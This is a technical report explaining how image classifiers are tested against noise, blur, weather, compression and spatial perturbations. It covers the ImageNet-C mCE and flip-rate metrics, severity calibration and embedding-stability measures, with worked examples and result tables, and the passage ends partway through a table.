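# Perturbation tests for image classifiers: noise, spatial changes, adversarial changes and what they leave untested

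## What a perturbation test measures

A perturbation test checks whether an image classifier, a program that assigns an image to one of a fixed list of classes, still gives the correct answer after someone alters the image in a way that should not affect the answer. For example, the tester takes a photograph with a known correct class, adds some noise or turns it by a few degrees, and runs the classifier again. A perturbation is any deliberate change to a test image. A corruption is a perturbation that imitates poor image quality, such as blur, fog or heavy JPEG compression, and the tester chooses it without looking at the classifier. Spatial transformations, such as rotation, shifting and scaling, move pixels around. To make an adversarial example, the tester searches for a small change that makes a particular classifier give the wrong answer.

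A perturbation test is what software engineers call a metamorphic test, which compares a program's outputs on two related inputs. *TestifAI* (2026), a paper on testing deep learning systems, treats image perturbations this way. The expected relation is invariance, meaning the output is the same before and after the change. Invariance is desirable only when the change is label-preserving, that is, when the original correct answer is still correct afterwards. If the object is painted over and the classifier still gives the same answer, it has failed.

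### Images, classes and accuracy

A classifier receives an image as an array of whole numbers. *Lecture 2* of Stanford's computer vision course (Li, Adeli and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an 800 by 600 pixel picture with three values per pixel, for red, green and blue, each between 0 and 255. None of these 1,440,000 numbers means "cat" or "truck" by itself, and the lecture calls this distance between numbers and meaning the semantic gap. Making the picture very slightly brighter by adding 5 to every value changes nearly every number the classifier receives, but a person would probably not notice.

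Most of the tests start from ImageNet-1k, a subset of ImageNet. Hugging Face's *Dataset Card for ImageNet* lists 1,000 classes, 1,281,167 training images and 50,000 validation images, which in practice serve as the test set. ImageNet's makers collected candidate photographs for each class through search engines, then paid online workers to confirm that each photograph contained an example of the class. A classifier gives every class a score and answers with the highest-scoring one. Top-1 accuracy is the share of test images on which that answer matches the label.

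In *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers*, Kisel, Volkov and colleagues (2026) describe ImageNet-1k as still the de facto standard, despite its age. On the 625 classes they studied, the classifier EVA-02 reached 90.1% accuracy with the original labels. They also tested general-purpose language models that accept images, by listing all 1,000 class names in the prompt and asking the model to choose one. GPT-4o, a 2024 model, reached 76.4%, with any answer outside the list mapped to the nearest class name.

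Whether a change preserves an image's label depends on the question as well as on the change. The example used throughout is a photograph of a person carrying a surfboard along a beach. If the question is what sports equipment it shows, the correct answer is "surfboard" and the person is irrelevant content, so blurring the photograph a little and erasing the person are both label-preserving. If the question is whether anybody is on the beach, a little blurring still preserves the label, but erasing the person does not. ImageNet-1k has no surfboard class, but COCO does. COCO is a collection of everyday scenes with 80 labelled kinds of object, and *Not Using the Car to See the Sidewalk* (Shetty, Schiele and Fritz, 2018) used it to study how far classifiers depend on surrounding objects.

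### Three definitions of robustness

"Robust" has at least three meanings in this literature, and *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) compares them. Here, $f$ is the classifier, $x$ is an image, $y$ is its label and $D$ is the source of the test images.

Average accuracy under corruption is

$$\mathbb{E}_{c \sim C}\left[\,P_{(x,y) \sim D}\big(f(c(x)) = y\big)\right]$$

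A corruption test applies each corruption $c$ in a set $C$ to the test images, measures the share that the classifier still gets right, and averages these shares over the corruptions. In principle, the average should weight each corruption by how often it occurs in the world. A benchmark with a fixed list usually weights them equally, so the score depends on which corruptions its makers chose. The formula in the 2019 paper has a misplaced bracket, and the version here follows Wang, Veldhuis and colleagues (2023). *A Survey on the Robustness of Computer Vision Models against Common Corruptions* also requires that the training images contain none of the corruptions in $C$.

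Average agreement with the classifier's own clean prediction replaces the label $y$ with $f(x)$, the answer on the unaltered image:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\varepsilon \sim \mathcal{E}}\left[\,P_{(x,y) \sim D}\big(f(\varepsilon(x)) = f(x)\big)\right]$$

Here $\varepsilon$ is a perturbation from a set $\mathcal{E}$, and Hendrycks and Dietterich have small ones in mind, such as a shift by one pixel. They call this quantity perturbation robustness, although this report uses "perturbation" more broadly. Measuring agreement requires no labels, because the comparison doesn't use the correct answer. *Beyond Accuracy* (2020), a paper on testing language models, notes that its invariance tests can also run on unlabelled data.

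Worst-case accuracy within a small budget is

$$\min_{\|\delta\|_p < b} P_{(x,y) \sim D}\big(f(x+\delta) = y\big)$$

where $\delta$ is an array of numbers to add to the image and $b$ is the budget. The symbol $\|\delta\|_p$ is a measure of the size of the change. With $p = \infty$ it is the largest change to any single value, and with $p = 2$ it is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. Read literally, the formula looks for one $\delta$ that does the most damage across all images together. Adversarial tests normally search for a separate $\delta$ for each image, and report the share of images on which no successful change turned up. That share is the robust accuracy.

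### A worked example

Suppose a tester makes five altered versions of the surfboard photograph and gives them to three classifiers. The answers below are invented. The budget $b$ is 8, with $p = \infty$, so a version is within the budget if every value has changed by less than 8.

| Version of the photograph | Largest change to any value | Classifier A | Classifier B | Classifier C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
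| Original | 0 | surfboard | surfboard | snowboard |
| Faint noise | 4 | surfboard | kite | snowboard |
| Slight brightening | 6 | surfboard | surfboard | snowboard |
| Heavy noise | 90 | snowboard | surfboard | snowboard |
| Motion blur | 120 | snowboard | surfboard | snowboard |
| Fog | 140 | kite | surfboard | surfboard |
| **Average accuracy, five versions** | | 2/5 | 4/5 | 1/5 |
| **Average agreement, five versions** | | 2/5 | 4/5 | 4/5 |
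| **Worst case within the budget** | | 1 | 0 | 0 |

B ranks first on average accuracy. A ranks first in the worst case, because B fails on faint noise within the budget, while A fails only on heavy changes outside it. B and C score the same on agreement, even though B is nearly always right and C is nearly always wrong, because C consistently makes the same mistake.

A's perfect worst-case score is provisional because the table checks only three images inside the budget (including the original, since $\delta$ may be zero), whereas the definition covers every permitted change. With 1,440,000 values and up to 15 permitted settings for each, nobody can try them all, and a proper search might well find a change that makes A fail. Any score from a finite set of trials is an upper bound on the true worst-case accuracy. Worst-case accuracy can never exceed accuracy on the original images, because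 a wrong answer on the original already counts as a failure at $\delta = 0$. Average accuracy under corruption can exceed accuracy on the originals, as it does for C, which scores 0 on the original and 1/5 on the altered versions.

Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What Paired Evaluations Reveal under Visual Perturbations*, give a bookkeeping that makes the relation between accuracy and agreement exact. Each pair of answers, one on the clean image and one on the perturbed, falls into one of five states. Let $k$ be the share of pairs in which both answers are correct, $h$ the share that go from correct to wrong, and $r$ the share that go from wrong to correct. When both answers are wrong, $s$ is the share in which the wrong answer stays the same and $w$ the share in which it changes to a different wrong answer. Then

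$$\text{accuracy after perturbation} = k + r, \qquad \text{agreement} = k + s$$

and the gap between agreement and accuracy is $s - r$. On a single image, both $s$ and $r$ are zero if the clean answer was correct, which is why A and B have matching figures in the table. C got the clean image wrong, repeated the error four times out of five and corrected it once, so its two scores differ by 3/5. For a classifier that is right on 90% of clean images, agreement and accuracy can differ by at most ten percentage points. For a weak classifier they can be very far apart.

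The same bookkeeping shows that the loss of accuracy is $h - r$, so corrections hide some of the damage. *VLM-RobustBench* (2026) reports both rates for models that answer questions about images. On MMBench, a set of multiple-choice questions, low-severity perturbations turned correct answers wrong at a rate of 1.79% and wrong answers correct at a rate of 1.05%. At high severity, the rates were 6.33% and 1.78%. At low severity, then, much of the instability cancels out in the accuracy score. Sui, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnosing Corruption-Induced Reliability Failures in Vision-Language Models*, found cases across 13 models where mild corruption even raised top-1 accuracy while the probabilities behind the answers became less reliable. They selected questions on which answers tended to shift, so their results do not show how often such cases occur in ordinary use.

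Hendrycks and Dietterich also tested methods that improved robustness by one definition but not by another. Adding batch normalisation, a step that rescales the values passing between layers, to a network called VGG-19 made it more accurate on corrupted images but less stable under small perturbations. Adversarial logit pairing, a training method designed to defend against adversarial examples, did little for the worst case once other researchers had found ways around it. But on a small version of ImageNet, it cut the rate at which predictions flipped under ordinary small perturbations by 41%. A claim that a method "improves robustness" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which of the three quantities improved.

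### Why testers modify old photographs

All these tests produce a synthetic shift, the term *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) uses when test images differ from the training images because somebody modified existing images to test robustness. A natural shift uses only unmodified photographs. Examples in the paper include ImageNetV2, for which researchers repeated the original collection of ImageNet's test images, and ObjectNet, which has photographs of household objects in a variety of scenes. *CNS-Bench* (2025) also lists rendered scenes and pictures from text-to-image generators as sources of test images. These fall outside both categories because they are neither modified originals nor photographs.

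Synthetic shifts became the default largely because they are convenient. Simple noise shows how little they need. If $z$ is an array of random numbers from a standard normal distribution, a noisy version of the image is

$$c_\sigma(x) = \text{clip}(x + \sigma z)$$

where clipping keeps each value between 0 and 255. The function takes the pixel values and nothing else, so it works on a surfboard, an X-ray or a page of text without adjustment. The number $\sigma$ sets the strength, or severity, and the tester can turn it up step by step to see where a classifier begins to fail. An adversarial change needs the classifier as well, but still no information about the scene. And since each altered image has exactly one original, any difference between the two answers comes from the alteration, which is not something one can say when comparing two separate collections of photographs.

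The larger saving is in labelling, because the altered photograph keeps the original's label, "surfboard". Sui and colleagues applied 19 corruptions at five severities to 849 questions, which gave them 80,655 altered image-question pairs without any new annotation. Testing natural shifts takes more work, because people have to find or take each new photograph and then check its label. *3D Common Corruptions and Data Augmentation* (Kar, Yeo and colleagues, 2022) cites the manual effort behind ObjectNet as a reason to prefer generated changes. Wei and colleagues make a similar complaint about physical tests, in which somebody photographs a screen or a print under different conditions.

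Reusing the label of $x$ for $c(x)$ assumes that the label is still correct. Strong enough fog can hide the surfboard completely, yet the classifier still loses a point for missing it. Errors in the original labels also carry over. Kisel and colleagues had annotators relabel 31,250 ImageNet validation images. In about 14% of them, the original label was not among the new ones, including some 4% for which no ImageNet class was correct. The annotators also found more than one valid label for 38% of the images, so a classifier can name an object that is in the picture and still lose a point on the original and every altered copy. Agreement scores avoid this problem, but only because they don't measure correctness.

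There is also a restriction that comes with using the pixels alone: the change cannot depend on what the picture shows. Standard motion blur smears the whole image equally, as Kar and colleagues point out, whereas with a real moving camera distant things smear less than near ones. Fog makes the problem easy to see in a formula. The usual optical model gives the foggy value at pixel $x$ as

$$I(x) = R(x)\,t(x) + A\,\big(1 - t(x)\big), \qquad t(x) = e^{-\beta d(x)}$$

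where $R$ is the clear image, $A$ the light from the atmosphere, $\beta$ the thickness of the fog and $d(x)$ the distance from the camera to whatever appears at that pixel. On the beach, the sea behind the surfboard should fade long before the board does. But $d$ is nowhere in the array of pixel values. Kar and colleagues obtained it for ordinary photographs from a second model that estimates depth, which gives plausible fog at the price of depending on that model's estimates. Erasing the person from the photograph calls for a different sort of information, namely which pixels belong to the person and what would plausibly lie behind them.

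## Testing with noise, blur, weather and compression

To run a corruption test, the tester chooses the corruptions, sets the strength of each, applies them to images the classifier did not see in training, scores the classifier's answers, and reports the scores with the settings used. Seemingly minor choices, such as whether to shrink a photograph before or after adding noise, can change the result.

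Researchers ran such tests before there was a standard one, and Hendrycks and Dietterich summarise several studies from 2017. Hosseini and colleagues made Google's Cloud Vision service, a commercial image classifier, fail by adding impulse noise, which sets scattered pixels to extreme colours. Dodge and Karam compared people with convolutional networks, then the usual kind of image classifier, on images with Gaussian noise or blur. People did better, even when the networks had extra training on the same distortions. Geirhos and colleagues found that training networks on particular corruptions did not help with others, and that people and networks made different mistakes. When researchers choose their own distortions, they can pick ones that favour their preferred method. Hendrycks and Dietterich proposed a fixed set partly to prevent this.

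### The corruptions in ImageNet-C

Their benchmark, ImageNet-C, has 15 types of corruption in four groups:

- Noise: Gaussian noise, shot noise, impulse noise
- Blur: defocus, frosted glass, motion, zoom
- Weather: snow, frost, fog, brightness
- Digital: contrast, elastic transformation (stretching and squeezing small regions), pixelation, JPEG compression

Each type comes at five severities, so every image has 75 altered copies. ImageNet's 50,000 validation images produce 3.75 million test images.

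Most of the corruptions are short programs. Gaussian noise, which resembles the grain in photographs taken in poor light, adds an independent random number to every pixel value, as in the formula for $c_\sigma$ above. Shot noise imitates the fact that light arrives in separate particles, so that a sensor counting them gets a slightly different total each time. With pixel values scaled to lie between 0 and 1,

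$$c_\lambda(x) = \text{clip}\left(\frac{\text{Poisson}(\lambda x)}{\lambda}\right)$$

where $\text{Poisson}(m)$ is a random whole number with average $m$, and clipping here keeps values between 0 and 1. Before clipping, the variance of the result is $x/\lambda$. Bright areas therefore get more noise than dark ones, and a smaller $\lambda$, which corresponds to less light, means more noise everywhere. Impulse noise leaves most values alone and sets a random share of them to the minimum or maximum. Since it treats red, green and blue separately, it produces coloured specks.

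Defocus blur replaces each pixel with an average over a disc around it to imitate an out-of-focus lens, which spreads each point of light into a disc. Higher severity levels use a larger disc. JPEG compression cuts the image into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels, describes each block as a mixture of wave patterns, and rounds the strength of each pattern. Coarser rounding makes a smaller file, removes fine detail first, and eventually makes the edges of the blocks visible.

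The program generates fog with the diamond-square algorithm. It starts with values at the four corners of a square, sets the centre to their average plus a random amount, and fills in the midpoints of the sides in the same way. It then repeats this on smaller and smaller squares, with smaller random amounts each time, and blends the resulting cloudy texture into the photograph. The texture is different for every image, but it doesn't depend on how far away the objects are.

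The severities range from barely visible to extreme, and at the highest severity some corruptions can hide the object altogether. Hendrycks and Dietterich also supply four extra corruptions (speckle noise, Gaussian blur, spatter and saturation) for tuning methods. They ask researchers not to train on the main 15, since a score on familiar corruptions overstates how well a classifier handles new ones.

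### From error rates to mCE

The raw result of the test is a list of 75 error rates. Let $E^f_{s,c}$ be the share of images that classifier $f$ gets wrong under corruption $c$ at severity $s$. A plain average of the 75 would be easy to understand, but Hendrycks and Dietterich wanted to allow for the fact that some corruptions are harder than others. They divide by the errors of AlexNet, a network from 2012, on the same images. The corruption error is

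$$\text{CE}^f_c = \frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E^f_{s,c}}{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E^{\text{AlexNet}}_{s,c}}$$

and the mean corruption error, or mCE, is the average of the 15 corruption errors. Papers usually give both as percentages.

Suppose a new classifier misclassifies 24% of the clean images, and 30%, 38%, 48%, 58% and 71% of the foggy images at severities 1 to 5. Its average error on fog is 49%. AlexNet's is 81.9%, so the new classifier's corruption error for fog is 49/81.9, or 59.8%.

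The relative corruption error compares how much each classifier loses, by first taking away its error on clean images:

$$\text{relative CE}^f_c = \frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5} \left(E^f_{s,c} - E^f_{\text{clean}}\right)}{\sum_{s=1}^{5} \left(E^{\text{AlexNet}}_{s,c} - E^{\text{AlexNet}}_{\text{clean}}\right)}$$

The formula subtracts the clean error from each of the five terms, as the brackets in Wang and colleagues' version make clear. AlexNet's clean error is 43.5%, so the example gives $(245 - 5 \times 24)/(409.5 - 5 \times 43.5) = 125/192$, or 65.1%. Fog therefore raises the new classifier's error by about two thirds as much as it raises AlexNet's. Relative mCE is the average of this figure over the 15 corruptions.

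People often misread mCE as an error rate. ResNet-50, a network that researchers still use as a reference point, has an mCE of 76.7 in the 2019 paper. This does not mean that it gets 76.7% of corrupted images wrong. It means that its errors are, on average over the corruptions, 76.7% as large as AlexNet's. An mCE can even exceed 100, as it does for a small network called SqueezeNet, which scores 104.4. Hendrycks and Dietterich list AlexNet's average error for each corruption, so anyone can turn the ratios back into error rates by multiplying:

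| Corruption | AlexNet, average error (%) | ResNet-50, corruption error | ResNet-50, average error (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 88.6 | 80 | 71 |
| Shot noise | 89.4 | 82 | 73 |
| Impulse noise | 92.3 | 83 | 77 |
| Defocus blur | 82.0 | 75 | 62 |
| Frosted glass blur | 82.6 | 89 | 74 |
| Motion blur | 78.6 | 78 | 61 |
| Zoom blur | 79.8 | 80 | 64 |
| Snow | 86.7 | 78 | 68 |
| Frost | 82.7 | 75 | 62 |
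| Fog | 81.9 | 66 | 54 |
| Brightness | 56.5 | 57 | 32 |
| Contrast | 85.3 | 71 | 61 |
| Elastic transformation | 64.6 | 85 | 55 |
| Pixelation | 71.8 | 77 | 55 |
| JPEG compression | 60.7 | 77 | 47 |
| **Average** | **78.9** | **76.7** | **61** |

ResNet-50 thus misclassifies about 61% of the corrupted images. In the table, its error rate ranges from 32% on brightness to 77% on impulse noise, a spread that the average alone doesn't show.

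Dividing by AlexNet's errors also changes how much each corruption counts. Cutting the average error on brightness by one percentage point lowers the brightness corruption error by 1.8 points, because AlexNet's error there is only 56.5%. The same improvement on impulse noise lowers its corruption error by 1.1 points. AlexNet is the usual baseline, but Hendrycks and Dietterich note that any other could be used, including an imaginary classifier that is always wrong, which would make mCE the ordinary average error. Two mCE figures are comparable only if they use the same baseline.

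### The 2019 results

The paper's main comparison covers seven networks, none of which was trained on the corruptions. The last column below shows a measure of stability, which the next subsection explains.

| Network | Clean error (%) | mCE | Relative mCE | Mean flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 43.5 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| SqueezeNet | 41.8 | 104.4 | 117.9 | 112.6 |
| VGG-11 | 31.0 | 93.5 | 123.3 | 74.9 |
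| VGG-19 | 27.6 | 88.9 | 122.9 | 66.9 |
| VGG-19 with batch normalisation | 25.8 | 81.6 | 111.1 | 65.1 |
| ResNet-18 | 30.2 | 84.7 | 103.9 | 72.8 |
| ResNet-50 | 23.9 | 76.7 | 105.0 | 58.0 |

ResNet-50 has a lower mCE than AlexNet (76.7 compared with 100), but its relative mCE is slightly higher, at 105.0. AlexNet's error rate rises from 43.5% on clean images to 78.9% on corrupted ones, an increase of 35 percentage points. ResNet-50's rises from 23.9% to 61%, an increase of 37 points. ResNet-50 does better on corrupted images because it does better on images in general, and corruption raises its error rate about as much as AlexNet's. Hendrycks and Dietterich concluded that robustness "in itself has barely changed".

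That conclusion depends on measuring losses in percentage points, which favours weak classifiers because they have less accuracy to lose. A program that labels every image "goldfish" is wrong on 99.9% of ImageNet's images, whether clean or corrupted, so its relative mCE is zero, a perfect score. Measuring the share of its accuracy that a classifier keeps on corrupted images gives a different result. AlexNet is right on 56.5% of clean images and 21.1% of corrupted ones, so it keeps 37% of its accuracy. ResNet-50 is right on 76.1% and 39%, so it keeps 51%. Whether ResNet-50 is more robust than AlexNet therefore depends partly on the definition of robustness, and readers can apply either definition if a paper gives both the clean and corrupted error rates.

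Relative mCE also gives a lot of weight to corruptions that affect AlexNet less. JPEG compression raises AlexNet's error by only 17 percentage points, so a model whose error rises by modestly more than that gets a large ratio. SqueezeNet's relative corruption error for JPEG is 229, and ResNet-50's is 132. For fog, which raises AlexNet's error by 38 points, ResNet-50's relative corruption error is 79.

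Other networks in the same paper did improve by this measure. DenseNet-121 makes more mistakes than ResNet-50 on clean images (25.6% against 23.9%), yet its relative mCE is 92.8. ResNeXt-101, a larger relative of ResNet-50, has a relative mCE of 80.1 and an mCE of 62.2. The lack of progress from AlexNet to ResNet therefore did not extend to every network available in 2019.

Scores have fallen further since. *Suppress and Diversify* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) reports an mCE of 66.5 for a ResNet-50 trained with a modern recipe and 53.6 for ConvNeXt-base, a convolutional network from 2022. If ConvNeXt's gains were spread evenly over the corruptions, its average error would be roughly 42%. The modern ResNet-50 has the same design as the one that scores 76.7, so the ten-point improvement comes from training alone. But such recipes alter the training images heavily, and some of the alterations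 may resemble the test corruptions, which the next section discusses.

Yang and colleagues also propose their own method. Early in training, it finds the filters in the network's first stage whose outputs change least under corruption and replaces the rest with rearranged copies of these filters. This lowered the modern ResNet-50's mCE to 61.5, but clean accuracy dropped from 80.7% to 79.5%.

### Stability from one frame to the next

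ImageNet-C measures how often a classifier is right. Its companion, ImageNet-P, measures how often the answer changes under alterations too small to matter. It takes each validation image and makes short sequences of more than 30 frames, using ten perturbations. In a brightness sequence, for example, each frame is very slightly brighter than the one before. (Four of the ten are spatial transformations, which have their own section below.)

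The flip probability is the share of steps at which the answer changes. If $a_j$ is the classifier's answer on frame $j$ of a sequence with $n$ frames, then for that sequence

$$\text{FP} = \frac{\text{number of frames } j \geq 2 \text{ with } a_j \neq a_{j-1}}{n-1}$$

and the score for a perturbation is the average over all its sequences. Noise sequences work differently, because each noisy frame starts afresh from the clean image, and there the comparison is always with the first frame.

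For example, a classifier might label six frames of the surfboard photograph "surfboard", "kite", "kite", "kite", "surfboard" and "surfboard". The answer changes in two of the five steps between neighbouring frames, so the flip probability is 40%. If these were noise frames, the formula would compare frames 2 to 6 with frame 1. Three of the five differ, which gives 60%. A classifier that switched to "kite" at the second frame and stayed there would score 20% by the neighbour rule, which measures flickering, and 100% by the first-frame rule, which measures departure from the clean answer.

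A model's flip rate is its flip probability as a percentage of AlexNet's, and its mean flip rate is the average over the ten perturbations. ResNet-50's flip rate for Gaussian noise is 59%, and AlexNet's flip probability is 23.65%, so ResNet-50's prediction changes on about 14% of the noisy frames, even though the noise is very faint. When the image gradually changes size, ResNet-18's prediction changes at 15.6% of the steps, or between four and five times in 30 steps on average.

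Like the agreement score in the previous section, flip probability does not depend on the correct answer. It also counts only changes in the top answer, so Hendrycks and Dietterich also measure how far the five highest-ranked classes move between each pair of frames. The two measures can move in opposite directions. Adding batch normalisation to VGG-19 improved its mean flip rate slightly, from 66.9 to 65.1, but worsened its top-five distance from 78.6 to 80.5. The loss of stability mentioned earlier was therefore in the ranking below the top answer.

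Current general-purpose models have a related problem with consistency. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 easy questions, some about images, arranged in families of four. One question is how many coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try, but their average fell to 85.8% when they had to be right consistently across repeated runs and the related questions in a family. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and more reasoning time helped much less with visual perception than with text.

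*Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* (Faisal, 2026) describes variants that change the wording, the objects or the layout, so this gap is not a drop under image corruption. A question about different objects may have a different correct answer, so the exam tests whether a skill is reliable, and often doesn't require the answer to stay the same. Part of the gap is also arithmetic. A model that is right 97% of the time on each of four independent tries is right on all four only 88.5% of the time. The same arithmetic applies to corruption tests, but ImageNet-C's averages don't show how often a classifier is right on every version of an image. A classifier with 90% accuracy at every severity may be failing on the same tenth of the images each time, or on a different tenth.

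### Settings that change the score

Classifiers usually take small images, often 224 by 224 pixels, so the tester has to shrink most photographs. Suppose the tester adds independent noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to each pixel of a photograph 896 pixels wide, then shrinks it to 224. If each new pixel is the average of a 4 by 4 block, averaging the 16 noise values reduces the standard deviation to $\sigma/4$. Shrinking also weakens blur, reducing a disc with a radius of 8 pixels to one with a radius of 2, but it doesn't change an even increase in brightness. The order of corruption and shrinking therefore affects both the relative difficulty of the corruptions and the overall difficulty of the test.

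Image size matters for the same reason. Hendrycks and Dietterich supply separate editions of ImageNet-C for networks that take other sizes. In an earlier version of the paper, *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Surface Variations* (2018), they warned that results on corrupted 32 by 32 images do not predict robustness on larger ones.

The file format also changes the test images slightly, which is easy to overlook. The ImageNet-C files are lightly compressed JPEGs, so an image with Gaussian noise also has a little JPEG compression, and an image from the JPEG category has been compressed twice. Compression removes fine detail, and noise is largely fine detail, so a tester who downloads the files gives the classifier slightly different images from one who generates the noise in memory. Random numbers add another small difference unless both sets of images were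 made with the same seed.

Severity numbers also cause confusion because each set of corruptions defines its own levels. In *A Causally Grounded Taxonomy for Image Degradation Robustness Evaluation*, Becker, Weiss and colleagues (2026) compare two programs that both offer a "Gaussian blur" with levels 1 to 5. One follows ImageNet-C, which is designed to stress classifiers, and the other comes from research on how people judge picture quality. The same level produces visibly different amounts of blur in the two programs. Becker and colleagues propose classifying every corruption by its cause (the environment, the camera, the processing or the transmission) and its visible effect, and measuring the actual strength of each level instead of relying on its number.

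One of their measures is the peak signal-to-noise ratio, or PSNR. If $\text{RMSE}$ is the square root of the average squared change in pixel value, then

$$\text{PSNR} = 20 \log_{10}\left(\frac{255}{\text{RMSE}}\right)$$

in decibels, and a lower number means a larger change. For ImageNet-C-style corruptions of COCO photographs, they found these averages:

| Corruption | Severity 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
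|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 22.3 | 19.0 | 15.8 | 13.1 | 10.6 |
| Brightness | 21.7 | 16.0 | 12.9 | 10.8 | 9.4 |
| JPEG compression | 28.1 | 27.2 | 26.7 | 25.5 | 24.4 |
| Elastic transformation | 14.4 | 12.8 | 18.7 | 18.6 | 18.2 |

Solving the formula for the size of the change gives about 19 per pixel value for Gaussian noise at severity 1, 75 for Gaussian noise at severity 5, and 15 for JPEG compression at severity 5. The strongest JPEG setting thus changes the pixels less than the weakest Gaussian noise. Elastic transformation is milder at severity 3 than at severity 2, and a measure built to follow human perception shows the same reversal. Accuracy on that corruption may therefore rise from severity 2 to severity 3 only because the images are less distorted.

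PSNR does not measure how difficult a corruption is for a classifier. Brightness and Gaussian noise have similar PSNR values throughout the table, yet AlexNet misclassifies 56.5% of the brightened ImageNet images and 88.6% of the noisy ones. Becker and colleagues present their measurements as descriptions of corruption strength and do not claim that they predict a model's performance.

ImageNet-C also applies its corruptions one at a time, but a photograph taken at dusk from a moving car may be dark, noisy and blurred at once. Combinations are hard to test because there are so many of them. In *TESTNAV*, Arif, Hartung and colleagues (2026) combined four corruptions (speckle noise, frosted glass blur, brightness and pixelation) at six levels each, counting "off" as a level, which makes $6^4 = 1{,}296$ settings. They tested every setting on 10,000 images from Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version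 of ImageNet, with a classifier that was right on 86.7% of the clean images.

Many of the settings ruin the image, so the researchers looked for those that greatly reduce accuracy while keeping the image close to the original. A setting qualified if no other did at least as well on both criteria and better on one. The researchers measured similarity in two ways. SSIM compares local brightness, contrast and structure, while KID compares whole collections of images by features that a neural network extracts. Under each measure, 27 settings qualified. Of these, 18 under SSIM and 23 under KID combined two or more corruptions, so tests of single corruptions would have missed them.

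Single corruptions are still a good starting point. Only 20 of the 1,296 settings use just one, and nine of those 20 qualified under SSIM, compared with 18 of the 1,275 combinations. For searching the combinations, Arif and colleagues offer a program that keeps the best settings found so far and varies them. Across all their benchmarks, which also cover text and computer code, it had to try between 36% and 89% of the settings to find every qualifying one. The order of the corruptions also matters, because blurring a noisy image averages away much of the noise, while noise added after blurring remains intact.

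A report that others can reproduce gives the clean error, the error for each corruption and severity, and the baseline if the report uses mCE. It also states the image size at which the corruptions were applied, the file format, the software version, the random seed, and whether the classifier was trained on any of the corruptions.

### Corruptions that depend on depth, and tests of object detectors

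Kar and colleagues used estimated depth to build the ImageNet-3DCC benchmark, which Wang and colleagues describe as an attempt at more realistic corruptions. Its 12 types include fog that thickens with distance, camera flash, and noise from low light. There are separate blurs for a camera focused too near, focused too far, moving sideways and moving forwards. Some of the other types, such as bit errors and two kinds of video compression, do not need depth.

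So far the extra realism has made little difference to which networks come out ahead. Yang and colleagues report both scores for a range of networks:

| Network | mCE on ImageNet-C | mCE on ImageNet-3DCC |
|---|---|---|
| MobileNetV2 | 86.2 | 82.8 |
| VGG-19 | 81.6 | 78.6 |
| ResNet-50 | 76.7 | 73.2 |
| WideResNet-50 | 71.7 | 68.9 |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 66.5 | 62.3 |
| ConvNeXt-base, modern training | 53.6 | 53.1 |

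The networks rank in the same order in both columns. mCE divides by the baseline's errors, which differ between the two sets of corruptions, so the lower numbers on the right do not show that depth-aware corruptions are easier. The depth-aware benchmark seems more useful for finding specific weaknesses, such as trouble with distant objects in fog, than for ranking networks. A later section covers whether either benchmark predicts accuracy on real photographs.

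The same corruptions can also be used to test object detectors, which find each object in an image and draw a box around it. COCO-C, which Michaelis and colleagues introduced in 2019, is a corrupted version of the COCO image dataset. The usual score is mean average precision, which is higher when a detector finds the right objects and places the boxes accurately. Yang and colleagues report that Faster R-CNN, a widely used detector, falls from 37.6 on clean images to 17.5 on corrupted ones, while YOLOv8s, a newer one, falls from 46.1 to 25.5. Both lose about 20 points, so neither is more robust by that measure, but YOLOv8s keeps a larger share of its clean score (55%, compared with 47% for Faster R-CNN).

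Elastic transformation moves parts of an image, but Becker and colleagues point out that the ground-truth boxes used to score object detectors stay where they were. A detector can therefore lose points for drawing a perfect box around a displaced object. They advise treating scores on this corruption with care, because the scores reflect errors in the test as well as the detector's mistakes. This problem doesn't affect classification, because the label "surfboard" is still correct even if the surfboard has moved.

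### Measuring the change before the answer

Many systems now start from a foundation model, a large general-purpose network that turns an image into a list of numbers called an embedding. A smaller component then uses the embedding for classification or another task. If corruption barely changes the embedding, the output of any component that uses it should be stable too. In *Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations*, Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested this on six models from the CLIP and DINO v2 families. OpenAI trained CLIP on images paired with text, while Meta trained DINO v2 on images alone. The study used nine perturbations, all also found in ImageNet-C.

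They scale every embedding to length 1, so that it is a point on the surface of a sphere in many dimensions. The original image and its altered versions give a cluster of points, and the researchers measure the radius of the smallest ball that contains them all. They call this DivergenceRadius. If $P(x,k)$ is image $x$ altered with setting $k$, $K$ is the set of settings (including "no change"), and $f$ now stands for the foundation model, then

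$$\text{DivergenceRadius} = \min_{c} \max_{k \in K} \left\| f(P(x,k)) - c \right\|_2$$

where $c$ is the centre of the ball. The value is 0 if nothing moves and can be at most 1. With only two points, it is half the distance between them, so a radius of 0.084 corresponds to an angle of just under 10 degrees between the embeddings.

Liu and colleagues prefer the ball to a simpler measure, the largest angle between any two embeddings, because the angle can understate how spread out the embeddings are. Three embeddings spaced evenly around a circle are as spread out as three points on a circle can be, and the ball that contains them has the maximum radius, 1. But the angle between any two is only 120 degrees, which scores 0.75 on their angle-based scale from 0 to 1. In practice, they found no perturbation that scattered the embeddings this widely, and both measures led to the same general conclusions.

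No model was best on every test. For models of the same design and size, the average radius under JPEG compression was 0.038 for DINO v2 and 0.084 for CLIP, but under defocus blur it was 0.146 for DINO v2 and 0.108 for CLIP. Larger models were more stable than smaller ones in the DINO v2 family but generally less stable in the CLIP family.

The researchers then measured accuracy on ImageNet. They used CLIP without further training, matching each image to the closest class name, and added a small trained classifier to the largest DINO v2 model.

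| Perturbation | CLIP, accuracy (%) | DINO v2, accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68.4 | 86.6 |
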